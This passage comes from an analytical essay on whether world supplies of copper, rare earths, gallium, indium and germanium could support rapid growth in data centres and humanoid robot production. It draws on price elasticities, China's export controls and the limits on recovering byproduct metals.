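| 100 million | 1.4–2.9% | 10% | 66–150% | 130–290% |
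| 1 billion | 14–29% | 100% | 660–1,500% | 1,300–2,900% |

Current production is far below the first row. Argus Media reports that market participants estimate production of 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and 890,000 in 2030. For 2035, Alden cites forecasts of 1.4 million a year from Goldman Sachs and 10 million from the Bank of America Institute. Nikolic expects 100 million a year in 2040 and 400 million in 2050. If output were 100,000 this year and doubled annually, it would pass 10 million in seven years and 100 million in ten.

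At any level of production, robots use a share of the world's NdPr about 50 times as large as their share of its copper. Robot production would therefore have to double about five and a half more times to use the same share of copper. If production doubled every year, robots would reach 10% of the world's copper between five and six years after reaching 10% of its NdPr. If it doubled every three years, the gap would be more than 16 years.

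Dysprosium supply tightens about one doubling earlier than NdPr supply, though the difference depends on how terbium is counted. Alden converts the 800 tonnes of terbium sold in 2024 into the amount of dysprosium it could replace and adds that to the dysprosium supply, for a total of 4,700 tonnes. Ten million average robots would take 12% of this combined supply, compared with 21% of the dysprosium alone. The combined figure is better if manufacturers can switch freely between the two metals, but terbium's price suggests that other buyers want it too.

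Alden also argues that a robot boom would shift demand from heavy rare earths towards light ones. This is true compared with electric cars, whose magnets need much more dysprosium, but more robots seem likely to leave the balance in the whole market roughly unchanged. On Alden's figures, a robot contains about 6.2 grams of dysprosium for every 100 grams of NdPr, while the world sells 5.4 grams of heavy rare earths, measured as the equivalent amount of dysprosium, for every 100 grams of NdPr.

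Aluminium and copper would run short much later than rare earths. Nikolic calculates that 400 million robots a year would need 10 million tonnes of aluminium, about 14% of primary output, and 2.4 million tonnes of copper, about 9% of current demand. That much copper would supply 60 gigawatts of data centres at 40 tonnes per megawatt. Nikolic gives no total for rare earths, but on Alden's figures the same robots would need 2.6 to 6 times the NdPr that the world sells today.

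### Fleets of a billion or more

Some of the largest published estimates cover all the robots in use rather than one year's production. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes Optimus, has predicted at least 10 billion humanoids by 2040. Adamas calculates that building them would take 186 times the world's annual output of NdFeB magnets, 14 times its lithium and four times its copper. Alden's figures imply somewhat less for the magnets, between 66 and 150 years of current NdPr sales. Ryan Castilloux, Adamas's managing director, told S&P Global (2026) that the multiple was more than 100 for magnets and more than 10 for lithium. Lithium output grew rapidly in 2025, which may be why its multiple fell.

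Rapid growth would make these totals harder to supply because it would concentrate demand at the end of the 15 years. Adamas assumes that factories build 5 million robots in 2030 and that output then grows by 99% a year, almost doubling each year. Factories would build nearly 5 billion robots in 2040 alone, which is about half of all the robots made by then and would require half the metal for the entire fleet. Magnet production that year would have to be 93 times its current level.

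The growth path can affect annual copper demand as much as the size of the fleet. S&P Global also considers 10 billion robots in use by 2040, but it assumes production grows more gradually, to 2.1 billion a year. At 8 kilograms of copper each, these robots need 16.5 million tonnes in 2040, or 59% of current demand. Adamas expects the robots built that year to need about twice current copper production, mainly because it assumes more than twice as many are built. For a fleet of 1 billion, S&P Global estimates production of 205 million robots a year and copper demand of 1.6 million tonnes, or 6% of current demand.

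Adamas doesn't expect 10 billion robots by 2040. In 2024 it forecast production of less than 1% of the level in its calculation, though it still thinks robots will be the largest users of NdFeB magnets by then. The calculation is useful for an AI-driven buildout because it shows how annual doubling affects magnet demand, whether or not Musk's date is realistic.

Demand would continue after the fleet stopped growing. Nikolic assumes that a robot lasts seven years on average, so a fleet of 1 billion would need about 140 million replacements a year. On Alden's figures, these would contain about one to two times as much NdPr as the world now sells each year. Much of that could eventually come from the old robots, if recyclers recovered their magnets.

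### Industrial arms

A buildout could use industrial arms instead of humanoid robots. Factories already use large numbers of these fixed machines to weld, lift and assemble. SMM estimates that each arm needs 20 kilograms of magnets, about eight times its figure for a humanoid. It expects China to produce about 868,000 industrial robots in 2026 and to use 18,300 tonnes of magnets in them, enough for 7 million humanoids.

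The figure of 20 kilograms of magnet per arm may be too high. Most arms have about six motors, so each motor would need more than 3 kilograms, whereas Alden's figure for the motor of a battery-electric car is 1.8 kilograms. SMM's total for Chinese robots in 2025 is also equivalent to about 6,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide, more than the 4,300 tonnes that S&P Global attributes to robotics worldwide. SMM expects the amount per arm to fall as manufacturers redesign their motors to save money.

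If each arm needs 20 kilograms of magnets, as SMM assumes, 10 million arms a year would need about 57,000 tonnes of NdPr metal. That is 65% of current world sales, compared with 7 to 15% for the same number of humanoids. Even at 5 kilograms per arm, the share would be 16%. Replacing humanoids with arms would therefore reduce magnet demand only if each arm did the work of several humanoids or used much smaller magnets than SMM assumes.

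## Moving existing metal from other buyers to the buildout

Building 100 gigawatts of data centres a year would take about 14% of the world's copper, and making ten million robots a year would take around a tenth of its neodymium and praseodymium. Other buyers use that metal today. Builders could get it by paying more, provided the metal can be moved and the other buyers would rather go without than match the price.

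Traders can easily move copper between countries, and they did so twice in 2026. The prospect of a US tariff raised the New York price above the London price, so copper kept flowing to the United States, as it had in 2025. Stocks in the warehouses of Comex, the New York metals exchange, rose from about 290,000 to 700,000 tonnes between September 2025 and September 2026, according to Investing News Network's *Copper's Sharpest Monthly Decline Since 2011* (2026). In November the flow began to reverse. Chinese importers had run short, and the premium they paid over the London price rose from under $100 a tonne to about $500, roughly 4% of the price. The bank BMO estimated that traders then booked 30,000 to 100,000 tonnes of copper for shipment from the United States to China, a voyage of about two weeks, according to finanzen.at's *Copper price erases Nvidia rebound as investors steer clear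 of metals* (2026).

### How far the price has to rise

Moving copper between countries is cheap, but persuading its users to buy less of it is harder. Economists measure their willingness with an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Suppose that the buildout adds *s* per cent to world demand, that supply has an elasticity of *e*ₛ and that demand has an elasticity of *e*_d, ignoring its minus sign. A price rise of *p* per cent brings out *e*ₛ × *p* per cent more supply and makes buyers give up *e*_d × *p* per cent of their purchases. Together these have to cover the extra demand, so

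*p* = *s* / (*e*ₛ + *e*_d)

If the buildout adds 5% to demand for a metal, with a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 0.2, the price rises by 5 / 0.3, or about 17%. Producers supply 1.7% more metal and other buyers take 3.3% less, so two-thirds of the buildout's metal comes from other buyers.

Published estimates for copper are lower than these. *Market Developments and the Power of Prices* (Bogmans, Pescatori and colleagues, 2024), a study for the International Monetary Fund, used annual data from 1960 to 2021. It identified changes in production or consumption that were specific to one country but large enough to move the world price, and measured how the rest of the world responded. Within a year, copper's supply and demand elasticities were both close to zero. If each were 0.05, a 5% shift would raise the price by 50%, and if each were 0.02, by 125%. The formula is accurate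 only for small changes, so the larger results are rough.

Supply and demand for other minerals also respond weakly to price. In *Understanding market sensitivity*, Shojaeddini, Alonso and colleagues (2025) estimated elasticities for 74 minerals and found that within a year supply and demand always changed by a smaller percentage than the price. The responses grow over time as companies expand mines and manufacturers redesign products. Bogmans and colleagues find that copper supply becomes significantly more responsive over five years, but their estimates for demand are imprecise.

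The speed of the buildout therefore affects the price as well as the quantity. Going from 30 to 100 gigawatts a year would add about 10% to copper demand. If the annual rate doubled every three years, this would take a little over five years, long enough for other users to adjust. If it doubled every year, this would take less than two years, and the near-zero elasticities would apply for most of that time.

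### What data centre owners could afford

A gigawatt of data centres contains 40,000 tonnes of copper, at 40 tonnes per megawatt. Copper cost $12,175 a tonne in London on 30 November 2026, so that much copper was worth about $490 million.

The processors cost far more than the copper. According to finanzen.at's *Copper price craters as AI, tariff trades unwind* (2026), NVIDIA's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion. That is about $460 billion a year. If the world builds 30 gigawatts a year, the top of S&P Global's range for this decade, buyers spend about $15 billion with NVIDIA for each gigawatt. The copper is worth about 3% of that. Its share of the total cost must be smaller, because the total also includes buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. If the total is assumed to be $40 billion per gigawatt, the copper's share would be 1.2%.

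An owner willing to spend an extra 10% of that $15 billion could therefore pay about $51,000 a tonne, more than four times the November price. Tom's Hardware describes data-centre developers as among the few buyers who can't easily delay or shrink a project when metal is expensive. A delay would also leave them with costly processors and nowhere to run them.

But copper is also a small part of the cost for many of the buyers that data centres would have to outbid. Wiring is a small part of the cost of a house, and motor windings are a small part of the cost of a washing machine. This is probably one reason copper's demand elasticity is so low. Data centres can afford a very high price, and they might have to pay one to obtain a modest amount of metal.

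As a rough estimate, if the copper price rises by a factor of *m* and other buyers have a demand elasticity of *e*, they cut their purchases by a fraction 1 − *m*^(−*e*). Other buyers now use about 27 million tonnes a year. The table counts only the copper they would give up, not any extra supply.

| Copper price | Copper freed at an elasticity of 0.2 | Copper freed at an elasticity of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
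| Doubled | 3.5 million tonnes (87 GW of data centres) | 0.9 million tonnes (23 GW) |
| Quadrupled | 6.5 million tonnes (163 GW) | 1.8 million tonnes (45 GW) |

If builders already use enough copper for 30 gigawatts a year, a quadrupled price would let them reach 75 to 193 gigawatts. That is 1.3 to 2.7 doublings, or four to eight years of growth at the slow rate and one to three at the fast one. Nobody has seen how users behave at such prices, since the London record, set on 9 September 2026, is $14,858 a tonne, according to Investing News Network's *Copper Price Update* (2026). Buyers who expected copper to stay near $50,000 would try much harder to replace it, so the table probably understates how much they would give up after a few years.

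### Who uses the metal now, and who has given way

Most copper goes into buildings, power grids and electrical equipment, followed by vehicles, appliances and industrial machinery. Aluminium goes mainly into vehicles, buildings, packaging and power lines. Some of these uses are easier to postpone or avoid than others. A drinks company can switch from cans to bottles within months, but a utility replacing a failed transformer can't wait for copper to get cheaper.

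The market for insulated cable provides the clearest evidence that data centres are replacing other customers. Egest Balla, an analyst at the consultancy CRU, told Tom's Hardware that data centres account for 4 to 5% of world demand for insulated wire and cable and will account for 9 to 11% by 2030. He puts the North American share at about 14%, apparently also for 2030. Orders from data centres helped cable makers make up for sales lost when American housebuilding and manufacturing weakened. Wire rod producers have turned towards data centres. Southwire, an American cable maker, is expanding a plant in Alabama to produce more of the medium-voltage cable that data centres need.

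This shows that the cable industry can serve different customers without waiting for a new mine. Data centres didn't necessarily outbid housebuilders, because housing demand had weakened for unrelated reasons and left capacity free. In a housing boom, the same orders would have faced more competition for that capacity.

There is little evidence on who has cut back because of the price. Nicholas Snowdon, head of metals research at the trading company Mercuria, said in November 2026 that copper demand was closer to a recession than to growth. High prices could have caused this, but so could rising interest rates and a weak economy. Balla says that, among data-centre operators, the small and medium-sized ones are starting to consider aluminium conductors. Aluminium cost $2,816 a tonne in early December, less than a quarter of the price of copper, according to newmoney's *Χαλκός*. If that pattern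 holds, smaller data centres may be among the first buyers to give up copper to the largest ones.

Prices are a poor guide to how much metal has moved. Copper fell by almost 16% in November, about as much as it rises in the worked example, while Chinese importers were paying record premiums for it. Analysts blame the fall on a strong dollar, fading expectations of a tariff and investors who had bought copper as a bet on AI. Over longer periods, demand seems to matter most. *What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?* (Capliez, Grekou and colleagues, 2026) studies more than a century of data and attributes the largest share of price movements to changes in demand for the particular metal.

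### The magnets in electric cars

Robot makers would have to bid against a different group of buyers, including electric-car makers, which are among the largest. Alden calculates how much magnet material went into the 21 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids sold in 2025. About 38% of the battery-electric cars had more than one motor, and Alden assumes that these had two. The table shows the steps.

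| | Battery-electric | Plug-in hybrid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 13.65 million | 7.35 million | 21 million |
| Motors | 18.8 million | 7.35 million | 26.2 million |
| Share using NdFeB magnets | 66% | 95% | 74% |
| Magnet per NdFeB motor | 1.8 kg | 1.1 kg | 1.56 kg |
| Total NdFeB magnet | 22,400 tonnes | 7,700 tonnes | 30,100 tonnes |

Car motors run hotter than robot joints, so car makers typically use the two most heat-resistant magnet grades, EH and AH. Heavy rare earths make up 4.25 to 5.5% of these magnets by weight, even after manufacturers have reduced the amount. At the midpoint of that range, the cars contained about 1,470 tonnes of heavy rare earths, or 31% of world supply, counting terbium as the amount of dysprosium it could replace. That would be enough for about 26 million humanoid robots, which need about 57 grams each on average.

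If robot production doubled every year from 100,000 in 2026, it would reach 26 million in 2034. Building that year's robots would take as much heavy rare earth as the whole electric-car industry used in 2025, and the next year's would take twice as much.

The comparison is less favorable for light rare earths. A robot contains over twice as much magnet as the average electric car, and Alden notes that 10 million robots would need more NdPr than a full year of electric cars. At 0.92 kilograms each, 26 million robots would need about 24,000 tonnes of NdPr, or 27% of world sales. Even if the car industry gave up all its magnets, most of that NdPr would have to come from other users, such as makers of wind turbines and industrial motors.

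The 26 million figure also depends on the grades Alden assumes for robots. If robots needed the same grades as cars, the cars' heavy rare earths would be enough for only about 9 million robots.

Robot makers might also struggle to outbid car makers. The average electric car contains about 70 grams of heavy rare earths, slightly more than the average robot. Even at $3,500 a kilogram, the average European price of dysprosium oxide in September 2026, that amount would add less than $300 to the cost of a car. Few car makers would stop production over that. They would more likely redesign their motors, and they already know how, since about a third of battery-electric cars use motors without NdFeB magnets. Alden expects magnets to go to the products that can least do without them, which would favour robots over cars.

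### A magnet is harder to redirect than a copper cathode

Copper cathodes that meet an exchange's standard are interchangeable. A rod mill can make the same rod from Chilean or Congolese metal and sell it for use in a house or a data centre. Copper becomes harder to redirect further along the supply chain, because household wiring has to be melted down before it can become medium-voltage cable or part of a transformer.

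Rare-earth metals become hard to redirect earlier, once a factory has made them into magnets. A manufacturer makes each magnet in a particular grade and cuts it to fit a particular motor, so a robot maker can't use the magnets from a cancelled car order unless they happen to fit. It has to get the metal or oxide before a factory turns it into magnets, or send the magnets back for recycling. The factory then has to produce new shapes and sizes, and the customer has to test them. Oxford Economics' *Policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare-earth magnet prices* (2026) similarly argues that attempts to use less of these metals give little protection against a sudden shortage, because they need investment and technical qualification.

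Converting the factories that use the metal also takes time. Sending a car plant's magnets to robot makers doesn't turn the plant into a robot factory, although some of its motor lines, machine tools and workers might be useful in one. These delays would shrink if AI systems could redesign products and reprogram machines quickly, but physical testing would still take time, especially for motors that have to last for years.

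The buyers who lose their metal would probably also appeal to their governments. House builders, car makers and utilities employ many people, and their customers would notice if copper doubled in price. Authorities already intervene over much smaller disruptions. In November 2026 the Shanghai Futures Exchange intervened when copper for immediate delivery rose more than $2,000 a tonne above the price for the following month. The proposed US tariff on refined copper, 15% from 2027 and 30% from 2028, has moved hundreds of thousands of tonnes before taking effect. Governments could also favour the buildout, as they favoured arms makers in wartime by ordering how metal was allocated.

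### China's rare-earth controls

Export controls have already stopped the market from moving some rare earths to the buyers who would pay most. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets made from them. The rule applies to buyers in every country. On 9 October China announced much broader controls. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export their own products if these contained more than 0.1% Chinese material or relied on Chinese rare-earth technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). President Trump responded by threatening a 100% import duty on Chinese goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

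Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and on 7 November China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that, the day before the rules were due to return, China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. The trade truce expires on the same day. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that China similarly extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States. A longer agreement is far from certain, because on 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China.

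In April 2025, China introduced the licences that limit supplies of dysprosium and terbium. It never suspended them, so headlines about a suspension can mislead. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) cites customs data showing that China exported no dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan in 2026, although Japan is the largest consumer of both outside China. By the end of September, dysprosium oxide cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China. UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* reports an Argus Media estimate that the price gap for yttrium, another of the seven licensed elements, was about 125-fold.

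A 4% premium was enough to send shiploads of copper across the Pacific. A dysprosium price 16 times higher in Europe has not closed the gap, so low offers from buyers can't be the obstacle. China also dominates the refining of neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) but doesn't require licences for the refined metal, and the price outside China fell in the third quarter of 2026 because of oversupply. Some of this NdPr is still hard to obtain in finished form, because a magnet that also contains dysprosium needs a licence.

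China also uses its export licences to bargain. In October 2026 its commerce ministry offered to keep approving rare-earth exports to Europe and said it hoped for help with Chinese companies' licence applications in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Western governments are also adding restrictions. From January 2027 the US Department of Defense will be barred from buying NdFeB magnets containing material that was mined, refined or processed in China. American buyers have already bid up the price of heavy rare earths from outside China, which leaves less for civilian robot makers.

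Robot makers in China could therefore take far more dysprosium from car makers than American robot makers could. China exported 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States in August 2026, 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). If exports continued at that rate and American robot makers bought every magnet, they could build about 1.9 million humanoids a year.

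## Metals that come only as byproducts of other ores

A high enough copper price eventually makes new copper mines profitable, but nobody mines gallium for its own sake. Bauxite contains an average of about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, and companies mine the ore to make alumina, the oxide that smelters turn into aluminium.

According to *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026), it takes about two tonnes of bauxite to make a tonne of alumina. The United States paid about $590 a tonne for imported alumina in 2025 and $580 a kilogram for imported gallium. A refinery that recovered half of the gallium in its bauxite would get 50 grams with each tonne of alumina, worth $29, or about 5% of what it earns from the alumina. If mining and refining cost nearly as much as the alumina sells for, gallium would have to reach almost $12,000 a kilogram, 20 times its 2025 price, to cover those costs by itself.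 Even then, the new mine would be a bauxite mine, and its owner would have a lot of extra alumina to sell.

Nassar, Graedel and Harper (2015), in *By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply*, examined 62 metals and found that 38 came mainly as byproducts in 2008. For 18 of the 38, including neodymium, dysprosium and germanium, a few countries also dominated production and almost none of the metal was recycled from discarded products.

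They also proposed a way to measure how far a metal depends on its hosts. If selling the metal brings in revenue *R* at a mine whose total costs are *C*, its dependence there is

100 × (1 − *R* / *C*)

with a minimum of zero. Gallium would score about 95 at the refinery described above. The score falls when the price rises, as happened with rhodium. In 2008 rhodium was so expensive that it scored 48, although no mine produced it as the main product. A byproduct can therefore come to pay for much of a mine, but for gallium this would take a far larger price rise than the one that followed China's export controls.

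### What chips, optical fibre and solar panels use

Data centres need semiconductors other than silicon to send light signals and convert power efficiently. Manufacturers use gallium nitride in power converters and gallium arsenide in lasers and radio chips. Schnebele estimates that 73% of the gallium used in the United States goes into integrated circuits and 26% into lasers, light-emitting diodes and similar devices.

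Lasers and detectors made of indium phosphide send and receive data through optical fibre. *Indium* (Crangle, 2026) reports that AI is likely to increase demand for indium phosphide. Most indium still goes into the transparent coatings of flat screens, so data centres could take some of it from display makers. The glass in optical fibre contains germanium, which is also used in infrared lenses and in solar cells for satellites.

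Solar panels could use far more of these metals than chips do, depending on the type of panel. *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts on the future contribution* identifies the limiting metal as silver for ordinary silicon panels, indium for thin-film CIGS panels and tellurium for thin-film cadmium telluride panels. CIGS panels contain about 2.5 grams of indium per square metre (Frenzel, *An abundance of key elements*), or 12.5 tonnes per gigawatt at 20% efficiency. Matching 30 gigawatts of data centres with 150 gigawatts of these panels would take almost 1,900 tonnes of indium a year, compared with world output of 1,100 tonnes. Builders would have to keep using mainly silicon panels.

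### The ceiling for gallium

The most of a byproduct metal that the world could produce in a year is

host ore processed × concentration in the ore × recovery rate

Gallium's host ore is bauxite. Alumina refineries dissolve the ore in hot caustic soda, and some of the gallium dissolves with the aluminium. Gallium builds up as the refinery reuses the liquid, and a recovery unit can extract the gallium with a resin. Refineries without such a unit lose the gallium in their waste and in the alumina.

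The world made 150 million tonnes of alumina in 2025, which took about 300 million tonnes of bauxite if each tonne of alumina requires two of bauxite. At 50 grams per tonne, that bauxite contained 15,000 tonnes of gallium. Gallium output was 900 tonnes, or 6% of that amount. All 440 million tonnes of bauxite mined that year would contain 22,000 tonnes of gallium at the same grade, but some bauxite has other uses or goes into stock.

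The next table shows how many more times data centres' demand could double at different recovery rates. It starts from about 100 tonnes a year, based on the IEA's projection for 2030, and leaves 800 tonnes for other users.

| Share of gallium recovered | World output | Doublings of data-centre demand |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as in 2025 | 900 tonnes | 0 |
| 11%, with existing plants at full capacity | 1,700 tonnes | 3.2 |
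| 25% | 3,750 tonnes | 4.9 |
| 50% | 7,500 tonnes | 6.1 |

If refineries recovered half the gallium in the material they process, the data-centre buildout could double about as many times before exceeding gallium supply as it could before using as much copper as the world consumed in 2024. Gallium would then look much less likely to be the first bottleneck, but someone would have to build the recovery units.

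The higher rates may be too optimistic. Frenzel, a geologist at the Helmholtz Institute Freiberg in Germany, argues that multiplying total ore by an average concentration is misleading because it counts gallium in ore that contains too little to be worth treating. His team simulated many possible combinations of mine sizes and ore grades. They concluded that, at 2014 prices and with the technology of the time, the world could have produced at least five times as much gallium as it did. *Quantifying the relative availability of high-tech by-product metals* (Frenzel, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2017) describes this comparison with actual production. Output has grown since, which leaves less room for expansion, but a higher price could raise the limit by making poorer bauxite worth treating.

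### Why refineries discard gallium

China made 62% of the world's alumina and 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025. Refineries elsewhere made 57 million tonnes of alumina from bauxite that probably contained about 5,700 tonnes of gallium, more than six times world gallium output, but they recovered almost none of it. The only refinery operating in the United States processed bauxite that would have contained about 70 tonnes of gallium at the average concentration, nearly four times what the country uses.

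The gallium market is so small that one large plant could depress the price. A refinery that makes a million tonnes of alumina a year, like the one that recently opened at Mempawah in Indonesia, would process about 100 tonnes of gallium. Recovering half of that would raise world output by nearly 6%. Ten such plants would raise it by more than half, and all their owners could lose money unless demand grew too. Frenzel says this is why smelters prefer to invest in their main product. Indium prices fell after 2015, when the Fanya Metal Exchange in China collapsed and the market lost a large buyer.

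A fast buildout would reduce this risk by creating large and growing demand. AI companies could also sign long-term, fixed-price contracts, which would cost them little because they need only small amounts of the metal. At the 2025 import price, 100 tonnes of gallium costs $58 million, about an eighth of the cost of the copper in one gigawatt of data centres.

### Indium and germanium from zinc smelters

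Indium and germanium come largely from zinc ore. Mines produced 13 million tonnes of zinc in 2025 (Tolcin, 2026, *Zinc*). Zinc concentrate is about half zinc, so this came in about 26 million tonnes of concentrate. Smelters treat the concentrate with acid to dissolve the zinc, and much of the indium ends up in a residue that they can process separately.

World indium output of 1,100 tonnes equals 42 grams per tonne of zinc concentrate. Most of the indium came from zinc, and if all of it did, the concentrate must have contained at least that much on average. Crangle gives a range of less than 1 to 100 grams per tonne for the zinc deposits from which producers recover indium. Concentrate is richer than ore, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much indium smelters waste, but it suggests they waste a much smaller share of their indium than alumina refineries do of their gallium.

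According to figures from Nassar and colleagues, indium output rose about 17-fold between 1975 and 2012, while zinc output at most roughly tripled. Smelters must therefore have already increased the amount of indium they recover per tonne of zinc at least fivefold.

Frenzel estimated that the world could produce at least 1,500 tonnes of indium a year in 2014. If that figure still holds, smelters could add about 400 tonnes to their 2025 output before they needed richer ore, higher prices or more zinc. That would be enough for 32 gigawatts of CIGS solar panels, which would power only about 6 gigawatts of data centres. *Assessing the global availability of by-product metals* also finds that indium output was growing faster than gallium or germanium output, relative to what ores could supply.

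Demand for indium is unlikely to increase zinc production. At 2025 prices, the indium recovered with each tonne of zinc was worth about $31, while the zinc was worth nearly $2,900. Doubling the price of indium would raise their combined value by only about 1%.

Germanium is harder to assess because most producers don't publish their output. Frenzel found that supply in 2014 could have been at least five times as large, with coal as a second source. He also found that a higher price would add little germanium from zinc ores beyond that, because most of the suitable ore was already worth treating.

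### Where recovery is already high

When producers already recover most of a byproduct, its supply can grow only about as fast as output of the main product. World alumina output rose by about 6% in 2025. World zinc mine output rose by 5.4%, according to the International Lead and Zinc Study Group's *Review of Trends in 2025*. At such rates, byproduct supply would take about 13 years to double.

When demand for a byproduct metal jumps, its price can rise sharply, as happened with ruthenium. Almost all ruthenium comes from mines that produce platinum or related metals. In late 2006 demand rose rapidly because hard disk drive makers needed more of it and speculators bought it too. Mines couldn't expand output quickly, so old stocks covered part of the demand. By February 2007 the price had reached $870 an ounce, nine times its level a year earlier.

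Silver is also mostly a byproduct, with about 71% coming from ores of zinc, lead, copper or gold. It is valuable enough that smelters seldom discard it. Higher silver prices can lead mines that produce mainly silver to expand, but those mines provide less than a third of supply.

| Metal | Main source | How supply could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Alumina refining | Recovery units at existing refineries |
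| Germanium | Zinc ores and coal | Recovery units, though current output is uncertain |
| Indium | Zinc smelting | Some extra recovery, then more zinc |
| Tellurium | Copper refining | Uncertain because data are poor |
| Silver | Zinc, lead, copper and gold ores | Mainly more mining of those ores |
| Ruthenium | Platinum mining | More platinum mining |

The metals for chips and optical links are mostly in the better position. *High‐Resolution Insight into Materials Criticality* (Fu, Polli and Olivetti, 2019) also presents evidence that the supply of the host metal may not directly limit the supply of several byproducts. Nassar and colleagues' warning about slow supply still holds for these metals over a year or two, because producers have to install the equipment first. Over a longer period, supply has room to grow, since Nassar and colleagues report recovery rates as low as 10% for some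 metals.

### Dysprosium comes with cerium

Rare earths are byproducts of one another. A mine can't extract dysprosium without also extracting cerium, because the same mineral grains contain both. Each deposit has its own mix, and producing more of one rare earth means producing more of all the others in it.

World sales of 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium metal are equivalent to about 3,100 tonnes of oxide, while mines produce 390,000 tonnes of mixed rare-earth oxides. Each tonne of dysprosium oxide therefore comes with roughly 125 tonnes of other oxides. About 33 of those tonnes are neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide, and most of the rest are cerium and lanthanum oxides.

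Building ten million robots a year would take about 12% of the world's heavy rare earths. Getting these by mining more average ore, rather than taking them from other buyers, would require about 47,000 more tonnes of mixed oxides a year. The neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) in that ore would roughly match what the robots need. About 34,000 tonnes of the oxides would be other, mostly cheap elements, so sales of the magnet metals would have to cover most of the mining and processing costs.

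Mining companies can partly avoid this problem by choosing different deposits. The clays of southern China contain a much larger proportion of heavy rare earths than most ores, and Nassar and colleagues list them among the few places where rare earths were the main product in 2008. Elsewhere, producers can separate dysprosium and terbium from ore already mined for its NdPr, as MP Materials plans to do. Like gallium recovery units, extra separation plants can raise output without more mining, but only until they capture all the heavy rare earths in that ore.

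### Prices and supply after China's controls

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. It added indium to its licensing system in February 2025. The table gives average prices per kilogram from the US Geological Survey, including those in *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

| Metal and market | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
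|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, imported into the United States | $365 | $439 | $580 |
| Germanium, Europe | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 |
| Indium, US warehouse | $244 | $351 | $370 |

Gallium's price also rose inside China, from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to Schnebele. World output then grew by about 6% in 2025, with all of the growth in China. Japan and Russia, the only other producers, still made about 3 and 6 tonnes respectively.

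American imports of gallium more than doubled in the year of the ban, from 11 to 25 tonnes. Primary producers outside China couldn't have supplied that much, so the rest must have been recycled metal, older stock or Chinese metal shipped through other countries. Buyers who needed only a few tonnes could therefore get round the ban by paying more, but a buildout that needed hundreds of tonnes would have more trouble.

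Germanium was harder to obtain. China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 but only 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, though higher imports of germanium dioxide offset part of the fall.

A byproduct's price can have little effect on whether a mine operates. Zinc mines in Tennessee supplied a nearby smelter with ore containing germanium until they stopped work in November 2023. The zinc price fell by 24% that year. The germanium price then roughly tripled by 2025, but the mines stayed shut, although their owner drilled for more zinc, germanium and gallium during the closure.

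The ban on sales to the United States has been on hold since November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but three days earlier China extended it to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force. Exporters still need licences, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, told VOA.

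These short extensions make new plants outside China a risky investment, because a plant might take years to repay its cost and China could ease its controls at any time. China also has about 700 tonnes of idle gallium capacity that it could use to push down the price.

### New recovery plants

Schnebele lists newly announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea but gives no capacities or opening dates, so it would be premature to count them as supply. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes one of the main projects, at the Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia, which the American company Alcoa owns. A large refinery could add substantially to supply. One near Collie, in the same state, can make 4.7 million tonnes of alumina a year. If its bauxite has the world's average gallium concentration, the amount needed for that output would contain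 470 tonnes of gallium, about half of current world production.

The US government is paying for earlier stages of development. In September 2025 the Department of Energy offered up to $6 million for research on recovering gallium from alumina refineries and zinc smelters. In November the Department of War awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. That award is about twice what the United States spent on gallium metal imports in 2025, which suggests the government wanted a secure supply and did not expect much profit.

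American mines could provide other byproducts too. In *By-product recovery from US metal mines could reduce import reliance*, Holley, Hammerling and colleagues (2025) estimated the amount of critical minerals that US mines dig up each year but don't recover. They found enough to reduce the country's dependence on imports. Holley cautions in Mines Newsroom's *US already has critical minerals it needs* that the minerals may not be valuable enough for companies to buy recovery equipment without government incentives.

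Restarting closed plants might be faster than building new ones. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium between 2013 and 2016, and Ukraine probably stopped in 2022. If the closed plants still work, plants outside China could make about 111 tonnes a year more than they do now, including from spare capacity in Japan and Russia. That is nearly six times what the United States uses, but if demand from the world's data centres doubled from the level the IEA projects for 2030, the increase would use up roughly all of it.

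## Metal already in use, and how fast scrap can supply it

Buildings, power grids, vehicles and machines contain about 20 times as much copper as the world refines in a year. Most of it isn't available to builders because it is still carrying electricity.

### How much metal is in use

Researchers infer how much copper is in use from production records because they cannot count it directly. Glöser, Soulier and Tercero Espinoza (2015) started with mining and refining data from 1910 to 2010. In models of this kind, researchers assign each year's copper to types of product, assume how long each type lasts, and calculate how much should still be in use. To estimate how much discarded copper was collected, Glöser and colleagues matched the amount of recycled metal in their model to the amounts that industry reported.

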